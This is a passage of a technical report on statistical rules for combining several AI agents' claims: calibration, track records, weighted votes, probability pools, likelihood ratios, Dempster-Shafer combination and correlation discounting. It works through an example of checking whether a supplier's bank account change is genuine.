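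Smoothing matters most when the counts are small. If D had checked only 20 genuine accounts and never returned a mismatch, the raw rate would be zero, and the rule would treat one mismatch as proof of fraud. The smoothed rate is 1/22, or about 5%.

The company needs both rates because a single accuracy figure can mislead. If 2% of requests were false, an agent that always answered "genuine" would be right 98% of the time. But it would give that answer for 100% of genuine requests and 100% of false ones, so its likelihood ratio would be 1 and its answer would provide no evidence about whether a request is genuine.

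Wu's formula leaves out evidence that the bucket itself may carry, since an agent may find it easier to write a grounded rationale when its conclusion is true. A criminal can also influence the bucket by writing a long, detailed email. Wu has not tested the estimated rates in practice.

### Track record by agent and subject

The Conflict Resolution Tracer of Jlassi and colleagues keeps a trust score for each agent in each subject. The basic score is the fraction of the agent's claims that were right. An agent with 9 right out of 10 gets the same score, 0.90, as one with 90 out of 100, although luck could more easily explain the shorter record.

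For high-stakes decisions, the Tracer uses the lower end of the Wilson 95% interval, a range of true accuracies that are reasonably compatible with the record. If p is the observed accuracy, n is the number of claims and z is 1.96, the lower bound is:

(p + z²/2n − z√(p(1−p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

| Record | p + z²/2n | Amount subtracted | Divisor | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 of 10 | 1.092 | 0.267 | 1.384 | 0.596 |
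| 90 of 100 | 0.919 | 0.062 | 1.038 | 0.826 |

The formula treats the claims as independent, so it would give too much weight to ten correct answers about one wave of nearly identical fraudulent emails.

Old results also lose weight. The Tracer moves a score halfway back to the neutral value of 0.5 every 30 days, so an agent with a score of 0.826 and no new results falls to 0.663 after 30 days and 0.582 after 60. The same rule raises scores below 0.5, so an agent at 0.20 rises to 0.35 after 30 days without any new results. A company may therefore prefer to let only scores above 0.5 decay.

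An agent that has earned trust in coding starts from neutral when it first works on a medical question. Keeping separate records stops its reputation from carrying over into a subject where it may be poor. This seems sensible because calibration depends strongly on the dataset, but each record takes longer to fill. The company would also have to decide how finely to divide subjects. Agent A's record on invoice amounts shouldn't count towards its record on bank accounts, but a separate record for each supplier would almost always be empty.

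Any such system has trouble scoring new agents. The Tracer starts them at 0.5, so an agent with a worse record could gain trust by returning under a new name. Switching from this starting value to a measured score is also awkward. After one correct claim, the basic score jumps to 1.0, while the Wilson bound is only 0.21 and takes four correct claims in a row to rise above 0.5. A company can avoid much of this by first testing a new agent on past cases with known outcomes.

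Track records helped the Tracer in a synthetic test. When Jlassi and colleagues set every trust score to 0.5, the Tracer decided only 32.6% of conflicts, down from 57.7%. Among the cases it decided, it chose a wrong value when the right one was available in 15.5%, up from 12.7%. The sources in the test had clearly different reliabilities, so the benefit may be smaller on real data.

### Should the rule use self-reported confidence?

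The Tracer leaves self-reported confidence out of its decisions so that an agent can't win by overstating its certainty. This also makes it unnecessary to compare confidence figures from different models. However, it means discarding a signal that can be useful. Khaitan and colleagues found that even a badly overconfident model tended to give higher estimates to problems it went on to solve, with an AUROC of 0.71.

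Faria, Moin and colleagues (2026), in *LabourCrew*, let the figure count for a little. Their agents argue opposing sides of questions about Bangladeshi labour law, and each claim receives a trust score:

trust = 0.35 × validity + 0.25 × fidelity + 0.20 × provenance + 0.20 × self-reported confidence

Validity is the share of cited passages that exist in the retrieved evidence. Fidelity is the share of quotations that match their source word for word. Provenance is an average retrieval score for the valid citations. A claim with no evidence scores zero, regardless of the agent's confidence.

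The 0.20 cap limits what an agent can gain by exaggerating its confidence, but self-reported confidence can still decide a close case. If agents A and D both cited their sources perfectly and had a provenance score of 0.80, A would get 0.95 and D 0.94, so self-reported confidence alone would put the email ahead. The other terms wouldn't correct this, because they measure how faithfully a claim quotes its source, and the email A quotes may be forged. This matters less for LabourCrew, whose source is the statute itself.

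LabourCrew accepts claims that score above a threshold. Faria and colleagues set the threshold using claims that a legal reviewer had labelled. They aimed to keep the rate of false acceptances at or below 10%, and measured 8.1%. Letting a language model accept or reject claims directly gave 14.7%. The threshold can correct for overconfidence that was already present in the labelled claims. If agents later became more overconfident, their claims would score higher and the threshold would be too low. The ablation tests remove agents and checks but keep the score's four weights fixed, so they don't show whether the confidence term helps.

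Some designs use confidence only to break ties. One baseline in *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems* (2026) picks the more confident of two agents after a debate. If they are equally confident, it uses a coin flip computed from the case's identifier, so that a rerun gives the same result. Breaking ties this way always produces a decision and never overrides a clear majority. But with two agents, every disagreement is a tie, so confidence alone would decide between A and D.

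*Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) proposes training agents to report calibrated confidence, and only then letting that confidence affect how much influence each agent has. This could preserve the useful information in confidence scores, but only for organisations that can train their own agents, and it doesn't protect against attacker-controlled agents.

Leaving confidence out seems to do little harm when the rule combines repeated answers from one model. Althoubi tested 280 combinations of weighting method, dataset and model, and none was significantly better than a plain majority vote. The weights came mostly from signals such as token probabilities and answer length, so the result is weaker evidence about confidence that a model states in words.

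For payments, a cautious compromise would let low confidence move a claim to a weaker bucket but never let high confidence move it to a stronger one. An agent could then gain nothing by exaggerating its confidence. Some evidence supports this caution. When Kaddour and colleagues took the lower of two estimates, one made before the work and one after, the expected calibration error (ECE) of GPT-5.2-Codex fell from 0.42 to 0.32.

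### Where outcome labels come from

Recalibration, buckets and track records all need past claims that are now known to be right or wrong. In the supplier case, the company can check a claim by phoning the supplier on a number it already had. Jlassi and colleagues update trust only after an outside check of this kind, so agents can't raise one another's scores by agreeing. They also warn that learning from these checks gives power to anyone who can influence the checks. For example, if a clerk calls the number in the suspicious email, the criminal can get a false claim recorded as correct.

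The company should label each agent's claim by whether the claim was correct, rather than by whether the final decision was good. Otherwise, agent A would get credit for good decisions in which the layer had overruled it. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) labels each step by whether the whole task succeeded, because a task may have many valid paths and individual steps can't be marked right or wrong. The ownership of a bank account has a definite answer, so the company can label claims about it directly.

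Labels often arrive late. A supplier may not complain about a missing payment for weeks, and by then the agent may be running on a different model or prompt. Wu advises re-estimating the rates after any such change. The company should leave a claim unlabelled until it has checked the payment, because counting claims as correct when nobody has complained would make agents that often return "genuine" look more reliable than they are.

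Correct labels can still mislead if they are old. Wu fitted isotonic regression to a forecasting model's scores on earlier business deals and applied it to later ones. This made the ranking of the later deals slightly worse, which Wu attributes to a change in how often deals succeeded.

Useful labels are also scarce. Only 162 of Wu's 1,000 labelled cases were eligible for use. The shortage is worse for fraud. If 2% of requests were false, the company would need about 4,900 requests to find the 98 false accounts in the bucket example. Wu suggests pooling rare answers into a shared bucket until there are enough of them.

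*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* describes a safer way to use self-reported confidence when labels are scarce. The method groups outputs by stated confidence, and people check a representative sample from each group. Suppose 800 of 1,000 claims have high confidence and 200 have low confidence. Reviewers check 50 from each group and find 45 and 25 correct. Weighting each group by its share of the claims gives an estimated accuracy of 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 50% = 82%, whereas a simple average of the 100 checked claims would give 70%. Exaggerated confidence would make the groups less useful, but it wouldn't bias the estimate.

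Bias usually comes from the choice of cases to check. If the company blocks every payment after a mismatch and never investigates, it won't discover agent D's false alarms. Wu left a similar gap by excluding cases where no reason could be determined.

Labeling with a language model can introduce a different bias. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) cites research in which model judges without a reference answer agreed with human experts mainly on questions the judges could answer correctly themselves. Labels from such a judge would be least dependable on hard cases, where the company most needs to know which agents to trust. Having people check a random sample of both paid and blocked requests through an independent channel avoids both problems, but takes some staff time.

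## Combining claims by votes, scores or probabilities

After establishing how reliable each claim is, the layer uses a formula to combine the claims into one answer. The simplest formula uses only the agents' answers. Others also use each agent's accuracy, or how often the agent gives each answer for genuine and for false accounts. In the supplier case, the main formulas all give "genuine" as the more likely answer, but their probabilities range from 0.53 to 0.76.

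### Majority vote

A majority vote returns the most common answer. In the supplier case, "genuine" wins by three to one.

The argument for voting goes back to Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. Suppose an odd number of agents answer a yes-or-no question, that both answers are equally likely beforehand, and that the agents make independent errors and are each right with the same probability, above 1/2. *Majority Voting and the Condorcet's Jury Theorem* (2020) proves that under these conditions no rule makes fewer errors than a majority vote, and that the vote's accuracy rises towards 1 as more agents join. If each agent is right 70% of the time, a majority vote is right 78% of the time with three agents, 84% with five and 92% with eleven.

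The theorem fails without independence, as *A Law of Large Numbers for Weighted Majority* explains. If eleven agents all repeat what one email says, and such emails are right 70% of the time, the majority is right 70% of the time too.

Majority voting can also work poorly when some agents are much more accurate than others. If three independent agents are right 90%, 60% and 60% of the time, the majority is right only 79% of the time, so the company would do better to follow the best agent alone.

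### Weighting votes by accuracy

A weighted vote gives more influence to more accurate agents. If an agent is right with probability p, the best weight is ln(p/(1 − p)), the log-odds that it is right. An accuracy of 90% gives a weight of 2.20, 60% gives 0.41, and 50% gives 0. In the example above, the best agent now outvotes the other two by 2.20 to 0.81.

Nitzan and Paroush proved in 1982 that no rule beats this one if the agents' errors are independent, both answers are equally likely beforehand, and the accuracies are known. In *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (2013), Berend and Kontorovich regard only independence as a serious restriction, because past data can show how common each answer is.

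The formula also uses a single accuracy for each agent, which can distort the result when an agent does better on one kind of case than the other. Suppose the agents in the supplier example always answer either "genuine" or "not genuine". Agent A judges 80% of genuine accounts and 60% of false ones correctly, an average of 70%. Agent D judges 85% and 75% correctly, an average of 80%. A, B and C each get a weight of 0.85 and D gets 1.39, so "genuine" wins by 2.54 to 1.39, which corresponds to a probability of 0.76. This is too high because A's "genuine" favours a genuine account by only 2 to 1, whereas an accuracy of 70% implies 7 to 3. D's "not genuine" is also stronger evidence than its accuracy implies, at 5 to 1 against a genuine account instead of 4 to 1.

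The rule can fail when accuracies are estimated from only a few cases. An agent with five right answers out of five has an estimated accuracy of 1 and therefore an infinite weight, and if two such agents disagree, the total is undefined. Smoothing the counts keeps the weights finite. For very short records, Berend and Kontorovich also analyse the weight p − 1/2, which is always finite but gives a highly accurate agent too little influence. With this weight, five agents at 60% would outvote one at 90% by 0.5 to 0.4, whereas with log-odds weights the single agent would win by 2.20 to 2.03.

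Berend and Kontorovich derive how many past cases are enough to guarantee good weights. For four agents and a 95% chance that every weight is within 0.5 of its true value, their formula requires about 2,600 labelled cases from an agent with 80% accuracy. This bound is cautious, since judging by the usual standard error, about 100 cases would give the same precision for one such agent.

Weights can also go out of date. *Good Enough is Better* points out that agents' performance degrades unpredictably when the kind of case changes, and proposes a way to set weights that guards against such shifts.

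### More than two answers, and no labels

Ai, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, extend the optimal weight to questions with K possible answers:

weight = ln((K − 1)p / (1 − p))

With four options, an agent that is right 40% of the time gets a weight of 0.69, because guessing would be right only 25% of the time. On a yes-or-no question, the same accuracy would give it a negative weight. The proof again assumes that the agents' answers are independent given the correct answer. It also requires shuffling the option labels so that each is equally likely to be correct. If all agents are equally accurate, the rule becomes a plain majority vote, so a company that runs one agent several times gains nothing from weights.

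These weights require answers that someone has marked right or wrong. Ai and colleagues propose a second rule, inverse surprising popularity, which needs only a record of how the agents answered the same questions. The record shows how often one agent chooses an answer when another agent chooses the same answer or a different one. For a new question, the rule uses these rates to calculate how many votes each option would be expected to get if the other agents had answered differently. It then picks the option whose actual vote count exceeds its expected count by the most.

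In one of their examples, two agents are always right and two guess on a yes-or-no question. When both guesses are wrong, the vote is tied at two each. But the two good agents always agree in the record, so if one had given the other answer, its partner would have too. This lowers the expected vote for the right answer to 1.67 and raises it for the wrong one to 2.33. The rule picks the right answer because it got more votes than expected. The rule is always right in this example, while a majority vote that breaks ties at random is right 7 times out of 8. The older "surprisingly popular" rule, which calculates expected votes from the answers the agents actually gave, is right 3 times out of 4.

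Ai and colleagues then tested the rules on simulated agents with accuracies of 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%, and on four older language models, including GPT-4o. The real tasks were choosing the better of two replies (UltraFeedback), answering four-option exam questions (MMLU) and predicting which women would drop out of a telephone programme on maternal health (ARMMAN).

| Test | Majority vote | Inverse surprising popularity | Optimal weights | Best single agent |
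|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, two options | 85.1% | 90.5% | 91.4% | 90.3% |
| UltraFeedback | 72.2% | 73.3% | 73.7% | 73.1% |
| MMLU | 89.3% | 90.0% | 90.4% | 91.0% |
| ARMMAN | 85.2% | 85.8% | 85.8% | 85.3% |

The simulation calculated the optimal weights from the agents' true accuracies. For the real tasks, the researchers estimated the accuracies without labels, either by fitting them to the agents' pattern of agreement or by treating the answers from inverse surprising popularity as correct. Both methods gave the same results in the table. Weights from the first method beat the majority vote in 47 of 48 cases, which covered 16 combinations of models on three tasks.

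With strong models, the gain was only about 0.5 to 1.5 percentage points, and on MMLU the best model alone beat every rule. However, identifying the best model would require labels.

The rules did much worse when models made the same mistake. On 13,886 MMLU questions where at least two of the four models chose the same wrong option, the majority vote was right 17.2% of the time, inverse surprising popularity 18.7% and the optimal weights 24.8%. Estimating the agents' accuracy from their agreement would be risky in the supplier case for the same reason. A forged email could make A, B and C agree with one another but not with D, and the method could then rate D the weakest agent.

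### Adding up hand-set scores

Many systems use hand-chosen scores. A fraud-detection system, for example, may add points for each warning sign and raise an alarm when the total reaches a fixed threshold. Wu's system, which identifies why past cases turned out as they did, works similarly. A reading of a long record adds 1.0 if it comes with a grounded rationale and 0.3 if it doesn't, while a reading of a short record usually adds nothing. The system returns every reason whose total reaches 1.0.

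Some designers add a bonus when several sources agree. Wu shows that if all scores are equal, the bonus has the same effect as lowering the threshold, so it can't improve the decisions.

A fixed threshold has a more serious fault, which Wu calls count-scale drift. Suppose that n sources each have a chance to assert a proposition, and k of them do. Each source asserts a true proposition with probability α and a false one with the lower probability β, independently of the others. By Bayes' rule, an assertion multiplies the odds by α/β, and a failure to assert multiplies them by (1 − α)/(1 − β). If π is the prior probability, then:

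log-odds = ln(π/(1 − π)) + k ln(α/β) + (n − k) ln((1 − α)/(1 − β))

A rule that requires v votes accepts every case where k is at least v. In a case that only just passes, k equals v, and the log-odds are:

T(n) = ln(π/(1 − π)) + v ln(α/β) + (n − v) ln((1 − α)/(1 − β))

The last logarithm is negative because α is greater than β, so T(n) falls by the same amount with each extra source. A fixed vote threshold therefore corresponds to a lower required probability each time a source is added.

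Wu gives an example with a true-positive rate α of 0.9, a false-positive rate β of 0.2 and a prior of 0.2. Each assertion adds 1.50 to the log-odds, and each silence subtracts 2.08. A claim asserted by two of three sources has a probability of about 0.39, while one asserted by two of six has a probability of about 0.001. The other values below come from the same formula.

| Sources consulted | Sources that assert | Probability that the proposition is true |
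|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.39 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.07 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.01 |
| 6 | 2 | 0.001 |

A rule that requires two votes accepts all five cases. A majority vote would reject two votes out of six, because the number of votes it requires rises with the number of sources. The drift is larger when the sources are more reliable. If α is 0.95 and β is 0.05, each extra source lowers the log-odds at the threshold by 2.94, because a reliable source's failure to vote for the proposition is strong evidence against it.

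All this assumes that silence is informative, meaning that each silent source had the chance to assert the proposition. If silence is equally likely whether the proposition is true or false, the last term is zero and the threshold doesn't drift. For example, the layer shouldn't count a document that a search never found as evidence against anything. An agent that crashed has provided no evidence either, but one that read the supplier's email and returned "insufficient evidence" may have provided some.

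Hand-set scores can also rank cases in the wrong order. Wu considers three buckets with these rates and scores:

| α | β | Likelihood ratio of an assertion | Hand-set score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.35 | 1.6 | 0.3 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 3 | 0.3 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 19 | 1.0 |

Suppose four sources from the weakest bucket all assert a proposition. Their scores total 1.2, which passes a threshold of 1.0, although together they favour the proposition by only about 6 to 1. Three sources from the middle bucket favour it by 27 to 1, but their scores total 0.9, which falls short. Any threshold that accepts the stronger case also accepts the weaker one. To avoid this, the scores would have to be proportional to ln(α/β) − ln((1 − α)/(1 − β)), which is 0.82, 2.20 and 5.89 for the three buckets.

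Wu's system has both faults, because its scores are set by hand and the number of sources ranges from 1 to 25. Wu's fix is to sum log-likelihood ratios, but the published results come from the old rule, so they don't measure the benefit of the fix. According to the theory, the share of returned answers that are correct should fall as the number of sources rises, and Wu could test this on stored records. The test would have to account for the possibility that some reasons are more common in cases with many sources.

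### Pooling probabilities

If each agent returns a probability, the layer can take a weighted average of them, called a linear pool. A logarithmic pool instead raises each probability to the power of its agent's weight, multiplies the results for each possible answer, and rescales these products to add up to 1. For a yes-or-no question, this is the same as taking a weighted average of the log-odds. The weights in each pool normally add up to 1. Both pools need calibrated probabilities, so the layer would first have to correct self-reported confidence.

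In the supplier case, with a prior of 0.5, the claims from A, B and C each correspond to a probability of 0.67 that the account is genuine, and D's corresponds to 0.17. With equal weights, the linear pool gives 0.54 and the logarithmic pool 0.53.

These figures are close to 0.5 because an average can't be further from 0.5 than the most confident agent's probability. If D had also returned a claim with probability 0.67, both pools would give 0.67. That is reasonable if all four agents rely on the same information. If their claims were independent, combining them would give odds of 16 to 1, or a probability of 0.94, so averaging would waste most of their evidence.

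*Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) explains that a single agent can veto an answer in a logarithmic pool by giving it a probability of zero, but not in a linear pool. If D reported 0 while the others reported 0.67, the linear pool would give 0.5 and the logarithmic pool 0. A veto may be useful when an agent has proof, but it also lets one faulty agent decide the case. The company can prevent vetoes by limiting reported probabilities to a range such as 0.01 to 0.99.

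Neither pool is fully consistent. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) describes two properties that a pool should ideally have and cites a result showing that no formula has both.

Ideally, the result shouldn't depend on whether new evidence arrives before or after pooling. Suppose two agents give probabilities of 0.5 and 0.9 that the account is genuine, and then the register returns a mismatch that counts 5 to 1 against it being genuine. If the layer pools first, a linear pool with equal weights gives 0.7, and the mismatch lowers this to 0.32. If the layer applies the mismatch to each agent's probability first, the probabilities fall to 0.17 and 0.64, which average 0.40. The logarithmic pool gives 0.375 in either order. *Composite Bayesian inference* (2015) shows that the logarithmic pool has this property whenever its weights add up to 1.

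The pooled probability of an answer also shouldn't depend on how finely the layer divides the other answers. Suppose two agents each give a probability of 0.6 that the account is genuine. One gives fraud 0.3 and a typing error 0.1, and the other gives them 0.1 and 0.3. The linear pool gives "genuine" 0.6 whether or not the layer treats fraud and error as separate answers. The logarithmic pool gives 0.6 if the layer merges them into "not genuine" before pooling, but 0.63 if it keeps them separate. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021) cites a proof that, for more than two outcomes, the linear pool is the only method that preserves unanimous opinions and calculates an event's pooled probability solely from the agents' probabilities for that event.

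Some statisticians don't see this as a flaw, because a pooled probability is nobody's belief and needn't behave like one. In a decision layer, though, the rule must specify the list of answers and the order of the steps. Otherwise, two programs could apply the same formula to the same claims and get different results.

### Adding log-likelihood ratios

Likelihood ratios measure how much evidence each claim adds, so the layer can accumulate them instead of averaging. The formula starts from the log-odds of the prior and adds the logarithm of each claim's likelihood ratio. In the supplier case, treating the four claims as independent gives:

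| Step | Odds that the account is genuine | Log-odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 1 to 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Agent A: "genuine" | 2 to 1 | 0.69 | 0.667 |
| Agent B: "genuine" | 4 to 1 | 1.39 | 0.8 |
| Agent C: "genuine" | 8 to 1 | 2.08 | 0.889 |
| Agent D: mismatch | 8 to 5 | 0.47 | 0.615 |

The order of the claims doesn't affect the final row. D's claim cancels most of the effect of the other three because it has a higher likelihood ratio, so nobody has to choose a special weight for registers. The result is also a probability, which removes count-scale drift and lets the company apply one threshold to cases with different numbers of sources.

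The result depends heavily on the prior, which votes leave out. If the company had started from a 98% probability that the account was genuine, the same four claims would give odds of 78 to 1. The rates must also be accurate, and the choice of bucket must not itself be evidence.

The layer should use a separate likelihood ratio for each answer an agent can return. Suppose agent A returned "genuine" for 80% of genuine accounts, "not genuine" for 10% and "insufficient evidence" for 10%, and that for false accounts the figures were 40%, 40% and 20%. "Not genuine" would then count as 4 to 1 against the account, and "insufficient evidence" as only 2 to 1 against. If the layer merged the two answers, both would count as 3 to 1 against. Wu recommends keeping them separate, which takes more data because there are more rates to estimate.

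This formula typically produces overconfident results when claims aren't independent. Each additional "genuine" from a reader like A doubles the odds, however many there have been already. If ten such agents all called the email genuine, the odds would be 1,024 to 1 before D's claim and about 205 to 1 after it, a probability of 0.995. As Shao and colleagues point out, combining reports with a shared source of error as if they were independent overstates the evidence. The 0.615 in the table is provisional because the layer still has to allow for the email that A, B and C share.

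Another common formula, noisy-OR, treats each assertion as a possible sufficient reason for accepting the proposition. If source i has a probability qᵢ of being sufficient, the combined probability is 1 minus the product of the (1 − qᵢ) terms. If each q is 0.5, one assertion gives 0.5, two give 0.75, three give 0.875 and ten give 0.999. The formula therefore offers little protection against repeated claims, although Wu argues that volume alone can't push it to certainty. It also can't account for evidence against the proposition, such as D's mismatch.

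### Dempster-Shafer combination

A probability of 0.5 can mean that strong evidence is evenly balanced or that there is hardly any evidence. Dempster-Shafer theory, which Arthur Dempster introduced in the 1960s and Glenn Shafer developed in the 1970s, represents these two situations differently. It divides a total mass of 1 among sets of possible answers. Mass on "genuine" supports that answer, while mass on "genuine or not genuine" is not committed to either.

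To combine two sources with Dempster's rule, the layer multiplies every mass from one source by every mass from the other. Each mass belongs to a set of answers, and the layer assigns each product to the answers that the two sets share, or counts it as conflict if they share none. It then discards the total conflict, K, and divides the remaining masses by 1 − K. Wilson (2013), in *The Assumptions Behind Dempster's Rule*, describes this as assuming that the sources are independent, then ruling out the combinations in which they contradict each other.

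For the supplier case, a likelihood ratio of 2 in favour translates into a mass of 0.5 on "genuine" and 0.5 on "undecided". D's ratio of 5 against becomes 0.8 on "not genuine" and 0.2 on "undecided". Combining A, B and C gives 0.875 on "genuine" and 0.125 on "undecided". The layer then adds D:

| A, B and C | D | Product | Goes to | After dividing by 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| genuine, 0.875 | undecided, 0.2 | 0.175 | genuine | 0.583 |
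| undecided, 0.125 | not genuine, 0.8 | 0.100 | not genuine | 0.333 |
| undecided, 0.125 | undecided, 0.2 | 0.025 | undecided | 0.083 |
| genuine, 0.875 | not genuine, 0.8 | 0.700 | conflict | discarded |

The support for "genuine" is 0.583, or 0.667 if all the undecided mass goes to it. The 0.615 from the likelihood ratios lies within this range.

### Zadeh's two doctors

Lotfi Zadeh raised the best-known objection to Dempster's rule in 1979. *A Real Z-box Experiment for Testing Zadeh's Example*, by Dezert, Tchamova and Han, uses a version in which two equally reliable doctors examine a patient. One assigns a mass of 0.9 to meningitis and 0.1 to a brain tumour, while the other assigns 0.9 to concussion and 0.1 to a tumour. The tumour is the only diagnosis they share, so the rule multiplies its two masses (0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01) and counts the other 0.99 as conflict. It then divides 0.01 by 1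 − 0.99, which gives the tumour a mass of 1. The combined result therefore treats the tumour as certain, although both doctors thought it unlikely.

This happens because each doctor gives zero to the other's main diagnosis. Multiplying ordinary probabilities would give the same answer. If each doctor instead gave 0.89 to their own main diagnosis and 0.01 to the other's, the tumour would get only 0.36.

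Shafer's justification of the rule suggests one defence. As Wilson describes it, each source sends a true message in a randomly selected code, and the recipient rules out any combination of codes that would make the messages contradict each other. If both doctors are certainly right about what they exclude, the patient must have a tumour. Wilson concedes that we often can't easily tell whether real evidence resembles such messages. An agent that may have read a forged email doesn't fit this account, because its message could be false.

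In 2005, Haenni replied that the problem lay in how Zadeh had modelled the case. R Project's *Zadeh Example* develops this reply, using masses of 0.99 and 0.01. It assumes that each doctor considered only two diseases and that at least one doctor's diagnosis is correct. "Meningitis or concussion" then gets 0.98, and the tumour's probability is at most 0.02. *DSmT* objects that Haenni solved a modified problem and left the original one open. The objection is fair, but the reply is still useful because it identifies the assumption that causes the trouble, which is that Dempster's rule needs both doctors to be right.

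Zadeh and Ralescu (2013), in *On the Combinability of Evidence in the Dempster-Shafer Theory*, argue that some evidence shouldn't be combined. Under their test, two sources are not combinable if one gives mass to a set that overlaps with none of the sets the other gives mass to. The two doctors' diagnoses fail this test because meningitis isn't on the second doctor's list. Yen (2013), in *Can Evidence Be Combined in the Dempster-Shafer Theory*, answers that the restriction follows from Zadeh's model of the theory and disappears if the masses are conditional on the evidence.

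Dezert and colleagues tried to settle the matter with an electronic circuit. A branch representing each doctor sent current through three lights, one for each diagnosis, in proportion to the doctor's masses. With both branches on, the currents corresponded to 0.45 for meningitis, 0.45 for concussion and 0.10 for the tumour, as in a simple average. The circuit was bound to give this result because it adds currents. It shows that averaging is physically possible, but doesn't establish that doctors' opinions should be combined this way.

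A layer can't reliably avoid bad results by refusing to use Dempster's rule when K is high. *Infinite classes of counter-examples to the Dempster's rule of combination* points out that theory provides no way to decide beforehand when the result is trustworthy. In the supplier case, K is 0.70 and the result is reasonable. Dezert and colleagues also describe cases where the second doctor's opinion has no effect on the result, whether K is high or low.

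### What other rules do with conflict

Other rules keep the conflict instead of discarding it. *A Simple Proportional Conflict Redistribution Rule* calculates the results of several such rules for Zadeh's example of the doctors.

| Rule | Treatment of the 0.99 conflict | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Dempster | discards it | tumour 1 |
| Smets | reports it separately | tumour 0.01, conflict 0.99 |
| Yager | moves it to "any of the three" | tumour 0.01, any of the three 0.99 |
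| Dubois and Prade | moves each part to the pair of diagnoses in conflict | tumour 0.01, meningitis or concussion 0.81, each other pair 0.09 |

Yager's rule is attractive for a layer that can abstain because it turns strong disagreement into a large undecided mass. In the supplier case, it would give 0.175 to "genuine", 0.1 to "not genuine" and 0.725 to "undecided".

Those figures come from combining D's claim last. If the layer instead combines A with D, then adds B and C one at a time, Yager's rule gives 0.575 to "genuine", 0.1 to "not genuine" and 0.325 to "undecided". The same four claims could lead to abstention or to a payment, depending on the order in which the agents finish. Dempster's rule gives the same result in any order, but with Yager's rule the layer has to combine all the claims at once or sort them into a fixed order.

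Several recent AI systems use these ideas. In *InfoGatherer* (2026), an agent questions a user and applies Yager's rule to each new answer, so contradictions increase its uncertainty. *EvidentialRAG* (2026) keeps the conflict between retrieved passages as a measure of uncertainty and uses it to decide whether to answer directly, answer and mention the conflict, or abstain. *Group Perspective Matters* (2026) uses Dempster-Shafer rules to combine evidence from language models that debate each other.

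*GSAR* (2026), a method for checking the claims of several agents, uses a simpler score than full Dempster-Shafer combination, which would need either independent evidence or an explicit model of how the evidence depends on a common source. Tool outputs from a single investigation aren't independent, and neither are three readings of one email. Switching from likelihood ratios to Dempster-Shafer masses doesn't correct for this dependence.

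## Discounting claims that come from the same source

In the supplier example, the layer reached a probability of 0.615 by counting the claims of A, B and C as three separate pieces of evidence, although all three agents read the same email. If the layer counts the email once, the odds that the account is genuine become 2 to 5 instead of 8 to 5, and the probability falls to 0.286, which makes "not genuine" the more likely answer. The layer can make this correction using the list of sources in each provenance tag, without any agent changing its claim.

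Statisticians call it double counting when the same email is counted once for each agent that read it. Counting it only once may overcorrect, however, because agents A, B and C read it separately. How much weight their agreement deserves depends on which errors they could share.

### Copies, rereadings and shared models

A copy repeats an earlier claim. If agent B had copied A's answer, B would be wrong whenever A was, so its claim would add nothing. A rereading is a fresh attempt to get the answer from the same document, so it can correct a misreading but not false information in a forged email.

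Agents may also make the same mistakes because they run on the same model, or on models with similar training data, even if they read different documents. Suppose A, B and C share a model that accepts a familiar sender address as proof of identity. All three will make that error, and so will any other agent that uses the model.

Provenance tags can reveal copies and rereadings, since a copy's tag lists the earlier claim and rereadings list the same document, but they don't reveal errors that come from a shared model. A tag can name the model, but the name doesn't show how often two agents err together, and models with different names may have learned the same mistake. Bara adds in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) that documents with no recorded source in common may still share an unrecorded one. Kawada and Kellis give the same warning in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*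 (2026) about agents that share a document collection or a tool.

Without provenance tags, the answers alone can't show whether the agents reached them independently. Bara proves this with two agents that are each right 70% of the time and give the same answer to a yes-or-no question. The answer has a 0.70 probability of being right if one agent copied the other, and 0.845 if they worked independently. A rule that uses only the answers must give the same probability in both cases, so it is wrong by at least 0.072 in one of them.

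### One claim or one majority per source

The simplest remedy is to keep one claim from each source and ignore the rest. But if the agents disagree, the result depends on which claim the layer keeps. If agent C had read the email and returned "not genuine", a layer that keeps the earliest claim would count the email for or against the account depending on which agent finished first.

Alternatively, the layer can take the majority answer within each source and count it as one claim. The email would then count as one claim for "genuine", whatever order the agents finished in. If the agents split evenly, the source contributes nothing.

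When A, B and C all agree, both methods give a probability of 0.286.

### Discounting by correlation

A finer method estimates how many independent claims the group is worth. If k claims have errors with correlation r, they are worth

k / [1 + (k − 1)r]

independent claims. For three claims with a correlation of 0.5, this is 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.5) = 1.5.

The formula comes from estimates with normally distributed errors. Suppose three agents each read an invoice total from the same document. Each agent's error has a part from the document, which all three share, and a part from its own reading. If both parts have a variance of 1, a single estimate has a variance of 2, and half of that is shared, so the correlation between any two agents' errors is 0.5. Averaging the three estimates divides the reading variance by three but leaves the document's variance unchanged, for a total of 1.33. The three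 estimates together are therefore as accurate as 2 / 1.33 = 1.5 independent ones.

Wu applies this discount to log-likelihood ratios. The layer puts claims with a common origin in one block, adds up their log-likelihood ratios, and multiplies the sum by 1 / [1 + (k − 1)r]. It then adds the blocks together. In the supplier case, A, B and C form one block and D forms another:

| Correlation r | A, B and C are worth | Odds that the account is genuine | Probability |
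|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 claims | 8 to 5 | 0.615 |
| 0.25 | 2 claims | 4 to 5 | 0.444 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 claims | 2.83 to 5 | 0.361 |
| 0.75 | 1.2 claims | 2.30 to 5 | 0.315 |
| 1 | 1 claim | 2 to 5 | 0.286 |

The company doesn't need a precise value of r, because "not genuine" is the more likely answer whenever r is above about 0.15. Having more agents read the email wouldn't necessarily change this. As k grows, the group's value approaches that of 1/r independent claims, so at a correlation of 0.5, any number of agents would be worth less than two independent claims. Their combined odds of at most 4 to 1 couldn't outweigh the register's 5 to 1.

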